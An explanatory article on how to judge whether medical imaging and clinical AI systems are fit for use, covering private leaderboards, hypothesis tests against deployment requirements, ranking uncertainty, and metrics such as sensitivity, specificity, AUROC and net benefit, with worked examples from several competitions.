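# Private leaderboards and hypothesis tests for deciding whether an AI system is good enough for clinical or other real-world use

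## What it means to say that an AI system solves a task

Researchers who build AI for medicine often compare their systems in public competitions. An organiser releases a set of scans, teams submit programs that interpret them, and a leaderboard ranks the programs by score. The ranking doesn't show whether any of the programs is good enough to use, which is what hospitals and regulators need to know. The standard statistical way to decide this is to fix in advance the minimum performance that the use demands, measure the system on cases its developers have never seen, and accept it only if a system below that minimum would rarely have done so well. In a competition, this means using a private leaderboard (a ranking on hidden cases) and a hypothesis test (a calculation of how easily luck alone could have produced the result).

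### A competition in reading mammograms

Suppose a hospital has too few radiologists for its breast screening programme. A company offers it the AI system that won an international competition in reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The hospital has to decide whether to let the system read its scans.

DREAM, an initiative that has run dozens of biomedical competitions, held one of this sort between November 2016 and November 2017, and 126 teams from 44 countries took part. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health care provider, supplied 144,231 screening examinations from 85,580 women, 952 of whom had cancer. For each examination, a program had to score how likely the woman was to be diagnosed with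 breast cancer within the next 12 months.

People in medical imaging call such a competition a *challenge*. *BIAS* (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019), a guideline for reporting challenges, defines a *case* as the data for which a program produces one result. In the DREAM competition's final ranking, each case was one examination. A *metric* is the formula that turns a program's results into a measure of performance. The *reference standard* is the procedure that supplies the answers counted as correct. *BIAS* avoids the more common phrase "ground truth" because these answers usually only approximate a truth that nobody can know for certain. In the DREAM competition, a breast counted as cancerous if a biopsy, a laboratory examination of tissue, had found cancer within a year of the scan. This reference standard is strong, but it would have labelled a breast healthy if a tumour in it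 went unnoticed for two years.

Teams want to know how they are doing before the end, so the organisers split the examinations at random. Half were for training, 20% for interim scores that everybody could see, and 30% for the final ranking. The ranking on the 20% was the *public leaderboard*. The 30% formed the *private test set*, meaning cases with known answers that developers cannot see, and the ranking on such a set is the *private leaderboard*. Organisers keep the two sets apart because a team can keep adjusting its program in response to its public scores until it does better on those particular cases but no better on new ones, which statisticians call *adaptive overfitting*. To limit this, the DREAM organisers scored at most nine submissions per team on the public part.

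Organisers differ in how strictly they guard the private part. In competitions on the AI platform Hugging Face, the system computes both scores for every submission but shows only the public one until the competition closes, according to the platform's *Understanding the leaderboard*. *Challenge design roadmap* (2024) recommends the stricter approach of scoring a single final submission from each team on a fresh test set. DREAM guarded the data more strictly. Teams never held the scans and instead sent their software to a secure cloud, where it ran behind a firewall.

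### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

Thirty-one teams reached the final evaluation. Two measures are enough to see what the best program would do in the hospital: *sensitivity*, the share of ill people it flags, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people it does not flag.

The radiologists who originally read these scans had a sensitivity of 85.9%, so Schaffter and colleagues set the programs to the same sensitivity and compared specificity. The best program's specificity was 66.3%. Among 1,000 women, about 11 of whom have cancer, as in the Kaiser data, that program would detect about nine of the cancers and recall about 333 of the 989 healthy women for further tests. Radiologists in ordinary US practice recall 90 to 100 of every 1,000 women, counting those with and without cancer. No single program outperformed the radiologists, and a hospital that let the best one read scans alone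 would have had more than three times as many recalls.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on a cut-off, because the system produces a score and somebody must decide how high a score triggers a recall. Suppose three ill patients get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy patients get 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.6, the system flags two of the three ill patients (sensitivity 67%) and correctly does not flag three of the four healthy ones (specificity 75%). If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 0.3, the system flags all three ill patients, but specificity drops to 50%.

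The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) measures performance without a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The seven patients make 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. The ill person has the higher score in nine of them, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect system scores 1. The best DREAM program reached 0.858, and the median across teams was 0.611 in the part of the competition that used the images alone.

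The AUROC is convenient for ranking because entrants need not agree on a cut-off, but a hospital always has to use one. Depending on that choice, a program's specificity and sensitivity can differ widely. In 2023 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran its own mammography challenge. Allegretto, in *Algorithms from RSNA's AI mammography challenge perform well*, reports that the top program had a specificity of 99.5% but a sensitivity of 48.6%, so it missed more than half of the cancers. Yan Chen, who led the evaluation, explained in a statement from RSNA (2025) that entrants had tuned their cut-offs to make alarms reliable and to avoid flagging healthy women.

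### Testing a system against a requirement

A *deployment requirement* is the minimum performance, on a stated metric, that a system must reach before anyone uses it for a stated purpose. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity above 80% and has a private test set that includes 50 women with cancer. (It would also want a requirement for specificity, but one is enough to show the method.) A system whose true sensitivity is exactly 80% would find 40 of the 50 cancers on average, but it might find 44 if the test set happened to contain many easy tumours. The hospital therefore has to set the pass mark high enough that a system with a true sensitivity of 80% or less would seldom reach it by luck.

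The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the system fails the requirement, here that its true sensitivity is 80% or lower. The burden of proof lies on the system, and the data must refute the assumption. A *false pass*, which statistics textbooks call a type I error, happens when the test declares that an unfit system meets the requirement. By convention many researchers accept a 5% risk of this and write it as α = 0.05. For a system at exactly 80%, the chance of finding at least 45 of 50 cancers is

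P(X ≥ 45) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(50−k), summed over k = 45 to 50, ≈ 0.048,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 50. The chance of finding at least 44 is about 0.103, which is too high. So the pass mark is 45.

*Power* is the probability that a system with a given true quality passes the test. If the system must detect at least 45 of 50 cases, one with a true sensitivity of 95% passes about 96% of the time. One with a true sensitivity of 90%, well above the hospital's requirement, passes only about 62% of the time. Failing on 50 cases is therefore weak evidence that a system is unfit, and a test with more cases would have more power.

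Many researchers prefer to report the same result as a *confidence bound*. If someone repeated the test many times with new patients, the lower 95% confidence bound would exceed the true sensitivity at most 5% of the time. A system that detects 45 of 50 cancers has an observed sensitivity of 90% and a lower bound of 80.1%. One that detects 44 has an observed sensitivity of 88% and a lower bound just under 78%. A system passes if its lower bound exceeds the requirement, which gives the same result as the pass mark. A system that scores 88% on these 50 cancers therefore fails an 80% requirement, which often surprises people used to reading leaderboards.

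This arithmetic assumes that the 50 women are a random sample from the *target population*, meaning all the cases the system is intended to be used on. The test cases in most competitions are far from a random sample of that kind.

### Insight challenges and deployment challenges

Adriënne Mendrik of the Netherlands eScience Center and Stephen Aylward of the software company Kitware worked out what this means for competitions, first in a short 2018 abstract, *Beyond the Leaderboard*, and then in a full 2019 paper, *A Framework for Challenge Design*. They treat a competition, or challenge, as a research study of how well algorithms perform. They divide challenges into qualitative ones, which explore a question, and quantitative ones, which test a hypothesis on a representative sample, following a distinction already used in research methods in fields such as education.

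An *insight challenge* is a competition designed to learn which kinds of method look promising. Its organisers may deliberately pick cases, such as extreme forms of a disease or scans with artefacts, to see where methods fail. They may also use a small set, or whatever data they have. They can draw conclusions such as "this family of methods copes well with this kind of image". Mendrik and Aylward suggest, for example, looking at what the top quarter of the leaderboard entries have in common. Insight challenges can also reveal which features of patients and equipment affect performance. For example, the scanner protocol and the patient's age can both affect programs that separate tissue types in brain MRI. The leaderboard is only a rough estimate, and the organisers can claim nothing about performance beyond their own data.

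A *deployment challenge* is a competition to find out whether any submitted system solves the problem, and its requirements are much stricter than those of an insight challenge. Mendrik and Aylward ask for probability sampling, in which chance decides which cases enter the test. In stratified random sampling, for example, organisers divide the population into groups and draw at random within each. The sample must also be large enough. The reference answers and metrics must represent the clinical problem as faithfully as the images do, which may take several insight challenges and much debate among experts. Organisers should also keep a hold-out set with a private leaderboard and, ideally, use a hypothesis test on that leaderboard to decide whether an algorithm solves the problem. In the 2018 abstract, an algorithm "solves" the problem if people could deploy it.

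The first-placed system in a deployment challenge may fail the test, in which case nobody has solved the problem. If five systems pass, their order matters little to a hospital that needs only one.

The DREAM competition has several features of a deployment challenge. It aimed to find out whether programs could match or beat radiologists. The test set had the same 1.1% cancer rate as the Kaiser screening population, the answers came from biopsies, and the private set held 25,657 women. But all of those women came through one US provider, and a hospital elsewhere cannot assume that its own patients resemble them. The organisers also ran the 20 best programs on 166,578 examinations from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. However, the best program's specificity, which would decide a hospital's workload, was 81.2% in Sweden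 and 66.3% in the US. Some of that gap comes from slightly different sensitivity settings (83.9% in Sweden and 85.9% in the US).

A prostate cancer competition called PI-CAI came closer. According to *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, its organisers registered the study protocol on a public clinical trials register. Their primary objective was to test whether AI was non-inferior to a panel of radiologists at finding clinically significant cancers on MRI. A non-inferiority test allows the AI to fall slightly short of its comparator, and the *non-inferiority margin* is the largest acceptable shortfall. The hidden test set had 1,000 examinations from four centres in the Netherlands and Norway. The review *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* reports that the AI reached an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.86 for the radiologists.

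### Why most imaging challenges cannot support a verdict

Mendrik and Aylward judged that most medical imaging challenges up to 2019 were insight challenges, whatever their organisers hoped. They attribute this mostly to the expense and time needed to assemble a random, representative set of scans with a first-rate reference standard. Ethical rules also restrict what researchers may collect. Organisers therefore settle for weaker "bronze standard" answers (such as one expert's judgement in place of laboratory proof), metrics that only indirectly reflect the clinical aim, and whatever scans they can get. The earliest challenges often reused images from another study by the organisers' own group. Later, groups that knew each other pooled their data, which added hospitals without making the choice of hospitals random. Mendrik and Aylward compare calculating a quantitative verdict from such data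 to running a t-test (a standard test for a difference between averages) on a sample that was not random.

*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 249 challenges from 2018 to 2023, containing 458 tasks. The median task had 102 test cases, and the data typically came from a single centre. For 49% of tasks, the organisers did not report how they had selected the cases, so a reader cannot tell what population the score describes. The review examined representativeness and data reuse, not whether the challenges could support a pass or fail decision. However, a challenge with data from one centre and no stated selection rule cannot support such a decision.

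If half of 102 test cases are ill, the test has 51 ill cases, about as many as the 50 in the hospital example, where a system with 90% sensitivity failed nearly four times in ten. Classification tasks, the type nearest to a yes-or-no diagnosis, had a median of 200 test cases. In a screening population like Kaiser's, 200 women drawn at random would include about two with cancer, and no pass mark on two cancers can separate a good system from a bad one.

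### Reservations about significance tests

Mendrik and Aylward propose a hypothesis test but also spend several pages on the problems with hypothesis tests. A significance test typically assumes random sampling and errors that follow a known distribution, and in medical imaging both assumptions often fail. Whether a result counts as significant also depends heavily on the sample size, on whether the test looks for a difference in one direction or both, and on the value of α, which researchers often choose arbitrarily. Mendrik and Aylward note that one psychology journal banned significance tests.

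Their most important complaint is that statistical significance differs from practical significance, which is whether a finding should change a decision. A program might trace the edge of a tumour slightly better than another program, and with enough scans the improvement will be statistically significant. But if the radiotherapist still has to irradiate the same safety margin around the tumour, the patient gains nothing. Their simulation also illustrated that a bigger sample doesn't always help, because noisy images or wrong labels in the extra cases can cancel the benefit of the larger number.

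Much of this criticism applies to the most common use of significance tests in competitions, which is to check whether one algorithm differs from another. The null hypothesis there is "no difference", and a large enough sample will reject it even when the difference is too small to matter. The criticism applies less to a test against a deployment requirement. Its null hypothesis is that the system falls below a level clinicians have chosen as important, so a rejection matters in practice, provided they chose the level well. The hospital can also set α to the risk of a false pass it is willing to accept, rather than follow a convention. The test is one-sided because a system that exceeds the requirement is not a danger. The objection about sampling still applies. If the cases are not a random sample from the target population, the 5% risk of a false pass applies to some other population, and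 no statistical correction can fully make up for not knowing which one.

The two authors also leave the hardest part to further research, which they say should look for metrics that would show when an algorithm is good enough for clinical practice. They give no worked example of a requirement, a pass mark or a sample size for a real clinical problem.

### From a requirement to use in practice

Put together with ordinary trial statistics, their proposal becomes a chain of five steps, each of which depends on the one before.

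1. The people responsible for the use state a deployment requirement: a metric, a threshold, a purpose and a target population.
2. An organiser draws a private test set from that population, obtains trustworthy answers, and keeps both away from developers.
3. Before anyone sees a result, the organiser fixes the hypothesis test, the tolerated risk of a false pass, and a sample size that gives a fit system good power. Then the organiser runs the test.
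4. The organiser limits resubmissions and allows for the number of entrants, because repeated tries give an unfit system repeated chances to be lucky.
5. A hospital that wants to use a system that has passed checks it on its own patients, decides what role it will have beside the staff, and keeps watching its performance.

The algorithm that won the DREAM competition did reach hospitals, after much more work. Therapixel, the French company behind it, says it worked with radiologists for three years to turn the algorithm into a product called MammoScreen. It also ran a study in which radiologists detected cancer better with the software than without it, and submitted the results to the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, which cleared the product. The FDA lists the third version as a reading aid for physicians who interpret mammograms, so the physician still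 reads the scan. Therapixel is now on its fifth version, the subject of an FDA (2026) letter in June. For the hospital with too few radiologists, that clearance covers software that helps the radiologists it has, but not software that reads scans alone.

Prostate MRI shows why the fifth step is needed even after strong results. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of a system called PI-CAI-2B on patients from outside its training data. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.89 in all three groups of patients, which suggests stable performance. The researchers then fixed a cut-off that favoured specificity and looked at two groups of men from screening studies. In one group, the system found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the other, it found about as many cancers as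 the radiologists and cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%.

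## Why first place on a leaderboard does not show that a system is good enough

Someone choosing an AI system may want to know whether system A is better than system B, or whether A is good enough for the job. A leaderboard doesn't show whether A is good enough, and often it doesn't even show whether A is better than B.

RARE25 was a 2025 competition to detect early cancer in people with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that slightly raises the risk of cancer. Doctors regularly examine these patients with a camera, and almost all the images show no cancer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) reports that 11 teams each submitted one final program, which the organisers ran on more than 25,000 private images. The winning program had an AUROC of 0.920, which looks strong.

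The organisers then set each program's cut-off so that it caught 90% of the abnormal images, and calculated what share of its alarms would be real in a clinic with one abnormal image for every 100 normal ones. The winner's share was 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for every real one, and no team reached 4%. The organisers did not set a pass mark, but they warn that so many false alarms can wear down doctors' trust and prolong procedures. The ranking was also uncertain. When the organisers redrew the abnormal images at random 1,000 times, the winner came first in only 60% of the samples.

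### A clear lead and a failed requirement

The hospital in the previous section requires a sensitivity above 80% and passes a system that finds at least 45 of 50 cancers. Suppose it also compares systems in pairs on the same 50 women. Cancers that both systems find, or both miss, don't help determine which system is better, so only the disagreements count. If A and B are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Suppose A finds 13 cancers that B misses, and B finds 3 that A misses. The chance of at least 13 heads in 16 tosses is 1.1%, so A is significantly better than B. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same cases, uses the same idea.

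| Systems | Cancers found, of 50 | Found by one system only | Chance of such a lead between equals | Pass mark of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 and 30 | 13 and 3 | 1.1% | both fail |
| C and D | 47 and 46 | 3 and 2 | 50% | both pass |
| E and F | 31 and 30 | 4 and 3 | 50% | both fail |

A can beat B and still fail the 80% requirement because the two tests have different null hypotheses. The first tests whether A's sensitivity is higher than B's, and the second tests whether it is higher than 80%. If A truly finds 75% of cancers and B finds 55%, adding test cases makes the hospital surer both that A is better than B and that A is unfit.

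The hospital can't tell whether C or D is better, but it has evidence that each exceeds 80%. The tie doesn't prove that they are equal, since 50 women are too few to reveal a modest difference. The hospital can choose on price or on how well the software fits its equipment. If many systems had entered, it would need a stricter pass mark.

Systems can also have similar scores because none of them works. MARIO was a 2024 competition on eye scans from patients with age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision. In one task, programs had to predict from a single visit how the disease would develop over the next three months. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (Zeghlache, Brahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning composite score was 0.306, against 0.833 in an easier task. Chance-corrected agreement with the reference answers stayed near zero.

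### Testing nineteen systems in pairs

Most leaderboards have far more than two systems. Lubonja, Bassi and colleagues (2025) introduce RankInsight, a software tool that tests every pair of systems, in *Auditing Significance, Metric Choice, and Demographic Fairness in Medical AI Challenges*. They applied it to 19 systems for *segmentation*, the task of outlining organs on a scan, using the public TotalSegmentator collection. Their main measure was the *Dice score*, which is twice the volume shared by the system's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of the two volumes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

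A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test compared each pair of systems, A and B. It takes the difference between their scores on each scan, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether those in A's favour are more numerous and larger than chance would produce. Nineteen systems make 171 pairs, so if all the systems were equally good and each test had a 5% risk of error, eight or nine pairs would show a false lead on average. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair's p-value must be below about 0.03%.

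Nearly all the systems built on nnU-Net, a method that configures itself for each dataset, significantly outperformed the systems from other families. But ten comparisons between nnU-Net systems were inconclusive, including some among the top three. Lubonja and colleagues concluded that the data did not support a definite top three.

They also tried a different metric for five organs that they class as tubular or elongated, such as the aorta and the pancreas. It measures the share of the outline that lies within a set tolerance of the reference outline. They kept the Dice score for four solid organs, such as the liver and the kidneys. STU-Net H had the best average rank on the solid organs but only the fifth best on the others, while STU-Net L tied for fourth on the solid organs and came first on the others. The same five systems filled the top five places both times. Because the organs and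 the metric changed together, we can't tell how much of the change in ranking came from the metric. But a hospital interested in blood vessels would still pick a different system from one interested in kidneys.

### How often a published lead could be luck

Few researchers run such tests. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical imaging AI. About 83% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only one gave confidence intervals. Christodoulou and colleagues could estimate the missing intervals for 77 papers, using a curve that relates a method's average Dice score to its spread across scans. The median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median gap between the best method and the runner-up was 0.01. In 64.9% of these papers, the runner-up's average fell inside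 the winner's interval.

That overlap is a warning sign, but it doesn't test the lead, because both methods ran on the same scans. If both do worse on the same scans, a small gap between them can be reliable even though each average is uncertain. A year later, much the same group took this into account in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025). For each paper, they calculated the probability that the runner-up is really at least as good as the winner. They used a Bayesian calculation, starting with no preference among the possible true accuracies and updating on the published results.

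Suppose method A classifies 75% of 500 images correctly and method B 74%. The probability depends on how often both are right on the same image. Papers rarely report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues measured it on other medical imaging tasks and used the median, 67%. Then both methods are right on 335 images, A alone on 40, and B alone on 35. Write p₁ for the true share of images that only A gets right, and p₂ for the share that only B gets right. B is at least as good as A if p₁ ≤ p₂. Given these counts, the ratio p₁/(p₁ + p₂) follows a Beta(41, 36) distribution, and

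P(p₁ ≤ p₂) = P(Beta(41, 36) ≤ ½) ≈ 0.28.

With 4,000 images and the same percentages, the probability drops to about 5%.

Of the 43 classification papers with enough information, 86% had a probability above 5% that their claim was false, and 58% had one above 30%. Of the 131 segmentation papers, 53% were above 5% and 25% were above 30%. Most of the papers therefore fall short of the usual 5% standard of evidence, often by a wide margin. This doesn't mean that 86% of the classification claims are false, since a claim with a 6% probability of being false is probably right.

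Small test sets are the main cause. The median was 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation, and the typical lead in both was about 0.01. Researchers would need at least eight times as many images for classification and ten times as many for segmentation to bring the probability below 5% for a lead of that size. Segmentation needs fewer images because each one yields a graded score, whereas a classified image is only right or wrong. Christodoulou and colleagues had to estimate how much the methods' results overlapped, but their conclusions held when they varied that estimate.

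### Ranges of possible ranks

If the tests leave many pairs undecided, organisers can publish a range of possible ranks for each system. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) constructs this range by testing every pair in both directions and correcting for the number of tests. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems that are significantly better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse. For example, if two of ten competing systems are significantly better than a given system and five are significantly worse, its range is third to fifth.

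The range of ranks a model could hold depends on what counts as one case. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted each of a model's 570,000 answers as a separate case, every model got a distinct rank. When they counted each subject as a case, which makes sense if the aim is to predict performance on new subjects, the ranges overlapped and three models could each have been fourth. A medical test set with many images per patient raises the same problem.

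A large enough test set makes even trivial differences statistically significant, so one proposal is to count a lead only if it exceeds a margin fixed in advance, such as two percentage points. A lead that exceeds the margin is large enough to matter, but the leading system can still perform worse than its intended use requires.

Some competitions report ties. *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (2025) describes a contest on heart scans blurred by breathing. The organisers compared the teams on 120 cases, found no significant difference between the top two, and declared a tie for first place. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) describes another contest, in which the organisers sorted the entrants into tiers. In one track, a single team was in the top tier and five methods shared the next.

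### One ranking for many clinical questions

An overall ranking can hide large differences between uses. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers wrote 25 kinds of question and applied each to 30 patients, for 750 cases in total. A system could answer yes, no, or one of two options meaning that the record was inconclusive. Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and systems next to each other in the ranking differed by at most 2.0 percentage points.

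Comparing all 120 pairs of the 16 systems on each of 25 kinds of question gives 3,000 comparisons. The system with the lower overall accuracy did better in 30.2% of them and tied in another 12.7%. Fourteen of the 16 systems came first or joint first on at least one kind of question.

Chance probably explains much of this, because there were only 30 cases for each kind of question. If one system had a true accuracy of 76% on every kind and another 70%, and their errors were independent, the weaker one would still come out ahead on about a quarter of the 25 kinds. But chance can't plausibly explain the results on the hardest kind, about a severity score for pneumonia, where accuracy ranged from 10% to 63%.

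The overall leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was wrong in about one case in four. When the record could not settle the question, it gave a definite yes or no 38.7% of the time. Its first place is also open to doubt, because it led the runner-up by only half a point and was one of the three AI models whose votes decided most of the reference answers. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the reference answers agreed with 91% of them. Chatrath and colleagues then counted an answer as correct only if the system had reached it without a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from an administrative code alone. Every system lost between 4.8 and 14.8 points, and the order changed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 72.7% to 57.9%.

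*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a way to calculate the range in which a system is likely to rank on a new clinical question, assuming the new task resembles the old ones. Rankings can also change with new patients. Zeghlache and colleagues report that the winner of the easier MARIO task dropped to fifth on scans from a clinic in Algeria, but those scans came from only five patients, so the new order is also weak evidence.

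### Leads that come from unequal conditions

A statistically significant lead can still come from something other than the system. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven published AI agents that write reviews of the biomedical literature, scoring them by how closely their reviews matched ones written by people. A careful conventional analysis, corrected for related topics and for the number of tests, found a winner in 14 of the 21 pairs of agents. But the top-ranked agent, LiRA, had received the reference list of the review it had to match, while most of the others had to search for sources themselves. Another agent ran on a different language model from the rest.

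Han and colleagues therefore check the conditions before they look at any scores. They estimate ε, the largest difference in score that unequal conditions could cause, and refuse to compare two agents if ε exceeds a tolerance they have fixed in advance. For the remaining pairs, they certify a lead only if

|observed gap| > q + ε,

where q is the allowance for sampling error. They refused 11 of the 21 pairs, including every pair with LiRA, and half of the 14 conventional winners were in those refused pairs. Of the ten pairs left, seven had a certified winner.

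Han and colleagues then gave all the agents the same reference lists, added commercial products and their own agent, SCRIBE, and calculated the range of possible ranks for each. LiRA could have ranked from 4th to 13th, and SCRIBE 1st or 2nd. SCRIBE scored 0.606 on a scale where 1 is human level. The score measures agreement with a human-written review, not whether the report is correct or safe. Han and colleagues warn that a high certified rank is not evidence that a generated review is fit for clinical or policy use.

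## Turning a practical requirement into a metric and a threshold

The hospital in the mammography example requires a sensitivity above 80%. Someone had to choose sensitivity over other measures, and 80% over 70% or 95%. If they chose badly, a system can pass a properly run test on hidden cases and still not help patients.

### Why accuracy misleads

The most familiar measure is *accuracy*, the share of all cases that a system gets right. Suppose 1,000 people attend a screening clinic and 20 of them are ill. A program that never flags anybody is right about the 980 healthy people, so its accuracy is 98%. A second program, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, finds 18 of the 20 ill people and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones. It is right about 900 people, so its accuracy is 90%. A requirement of 95% accuracy would accept the first program and reject the second, even though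 only the second finds any ill people.

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. The silent program makes 20 errors, all of them untreated patients. The working program makes 100, of which two are untreated patients and 98 are healthy people who go through an unnecessary follow-up examination. Whether 18 fewer untreated patients justify 98 unnecessary follow-ups depends on how dangerous the disease is and how unpleasant the follow-up is, neither of which is reflected in accuracy.

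*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares 32 measures for programs that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Accuracy and similar measures are *improper* at most of the cut-offs that doctors would use, meaning a program with wrong risk estimates can outscore one with correct estimates. F1, a popular score that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are real, fared worst of the 32. The paper recommends the AUROC, a plot of predicted against observed risk, a plot of the predicted risks of ill and healthy people, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit.

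### Net benefit

*Net benefit* is the number of ill people found minus a penalty for false alarms, per person tested. The penalty for each false alarm depends on the *threshold probability*, t, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor and patient would want to act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. This doctor's threshold is 10%. The doctor accepts up to nine needless biopsies to find one cancer, and so regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

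The same reasoning works for any threshold. Let B be the good that acting does for an ill person, and H the harm that it does to a healthy one. At probability t the doctor is undecided, so the expected good equals the expected harm:

t × B = (1 − t) × H, and therefore H/B = t/(1 − t).

Each false alarm therefore cancels t/(1 − t) of an ill person found, which gives

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

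where TP (true positives) is the number of ill people flagged, FP (false positives) is the number of healthy people flagged, and n is everybody tested.

If the clinic sets t at 5%, then t/(1 − t) is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel the benefit of finding one ill person. Per 1,000 people, the working program finds 18 who are ill and raises 98 false alarms, which cancel about 5.2 of those finds and leave 12.8. The program does as much good as a test that found 12.8 ill people and raised no false alarms. Flagging everybody finds all 20 ill people, but the 980 false alarms cancel 51.6, for a net of −31.6.

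| Strategy | Ill people found, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Accuracy | Net benefit at t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Working program | 18 | 98 | 90% | 0.013 |
| Flag everybody | 20 | 980 | 2% | −0.032 |

The comparison should include flagging everybody and flagging nobody because clinics do both. For example, urologists have routinely offered a biopsy to every man with a raised level of PSA, a blood protein that can indicate prostate cancer. A program that can't improve on that policy isn't useful to them.

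The working program is the best of the three strategies for any threshold between about 0.2% and 15.5%. The upper limit is the share of its alarms that are real (18 of 116), so a clinic that requires a higher probability before it acts would do better to ignore the program. The lower limit is the share of ill people among those it clears (2 of 884). In the RARE25 competition on early cancer in the gullet, only 3.5% of the winner's alarms would be real in a clinic, so the winner beats having no program only if doctors think a missed abnormal image is at least 28 times as bad as a false alarm.

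At t = 50%, one false alarm cancels one ill person found, and net benefit ranks programs in the same order as accuracy. A team that chooses the most accurate program therefore assumes, usually without noticing, that a missed illness is no worse than a false alarm.

A program can meet a requirement stated as an AUROC even if its predicted risks are wrong. If a program's predicted risks of prostate cancer were all divided by ten, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC wouldn't change, but a man with a 40% risk would be told 4% and might turn down a biopsy. Real programs have had similar problems. *Decision curve analysis* describes a study of two prostate risk models in which the one with the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) was miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted risks didn't match the observed ones. Vickers and colleagues report from the same study that one model had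 a lower net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man at raised risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

### From a system's role to its minimum sensitivity and specificity

Net benefit reduces performance to one number, but many medical requirements consist of two, a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) calls these *minimally acceptable criteria* and explains how to set them. Researchers first describe how doctors handle the disease now, including which patients they see, in what setting, and with which other tests. They decide where the new test will fit in and estimate how many of the patients will have the disease. They then trace what happens to each patient after a right or a wrong result, and decide how many missed cases and how many false alarms would be acceptable per 100 patients. They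 write down the two minimums and calculate the sample size only after these steps.

A test has to meet the minimums for both sensitivity and specificity, so the null hypothesis is that it falls short on at least one of them. The trial of an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease, for example, required sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. A minimum for sensitivity alone would be nearly useless, because lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity. A program that flagged every woman would find all 50 of the hospital's cancers.

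The minimum sensitivity and specificity depend mostly on the test's role. A *triage* test comes before an existing test and decides who needs it. Korevaar and colleagues note that a triage test with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of only 30% can be useful, since it spares 30% of healthy people further tests and misses one ill person in 1,000. An *add-on* test comes after the existing one and generally needs a higher specificity, because a positive result may lead straight to treatment. Software that rereads scans after a radiologist has a similar role, and should be judged by how many extra cancers the radiologist and the software find together and how many extra recalls they cause. A *replacement* should usually be at least as good as the existing test on both measures.

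Software that works alone needs especially high sensitivity, because nobody checks what it clears. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses programs that would report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which UK rules currently forbid. Developers have reached sensitivities above 99% by accepting specificities between 28% and 67%. Such a program would clear roughly a quarter to two thirds of the normal X-rays and leave the rest to radiologists. Nash and colleagues propose that such a program should be non-inferior to the standards that the Royal College of Radiologists sets for people who report chest X-rays.

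They also warn that "normal" has no agreed definition. An elderly patient with an old, harmless scar on the lung might count as normal under one definition and abnormal under another. The same program would then have a different specificity under each, so a requirement has to include the definition of the disease as well as the numbers.

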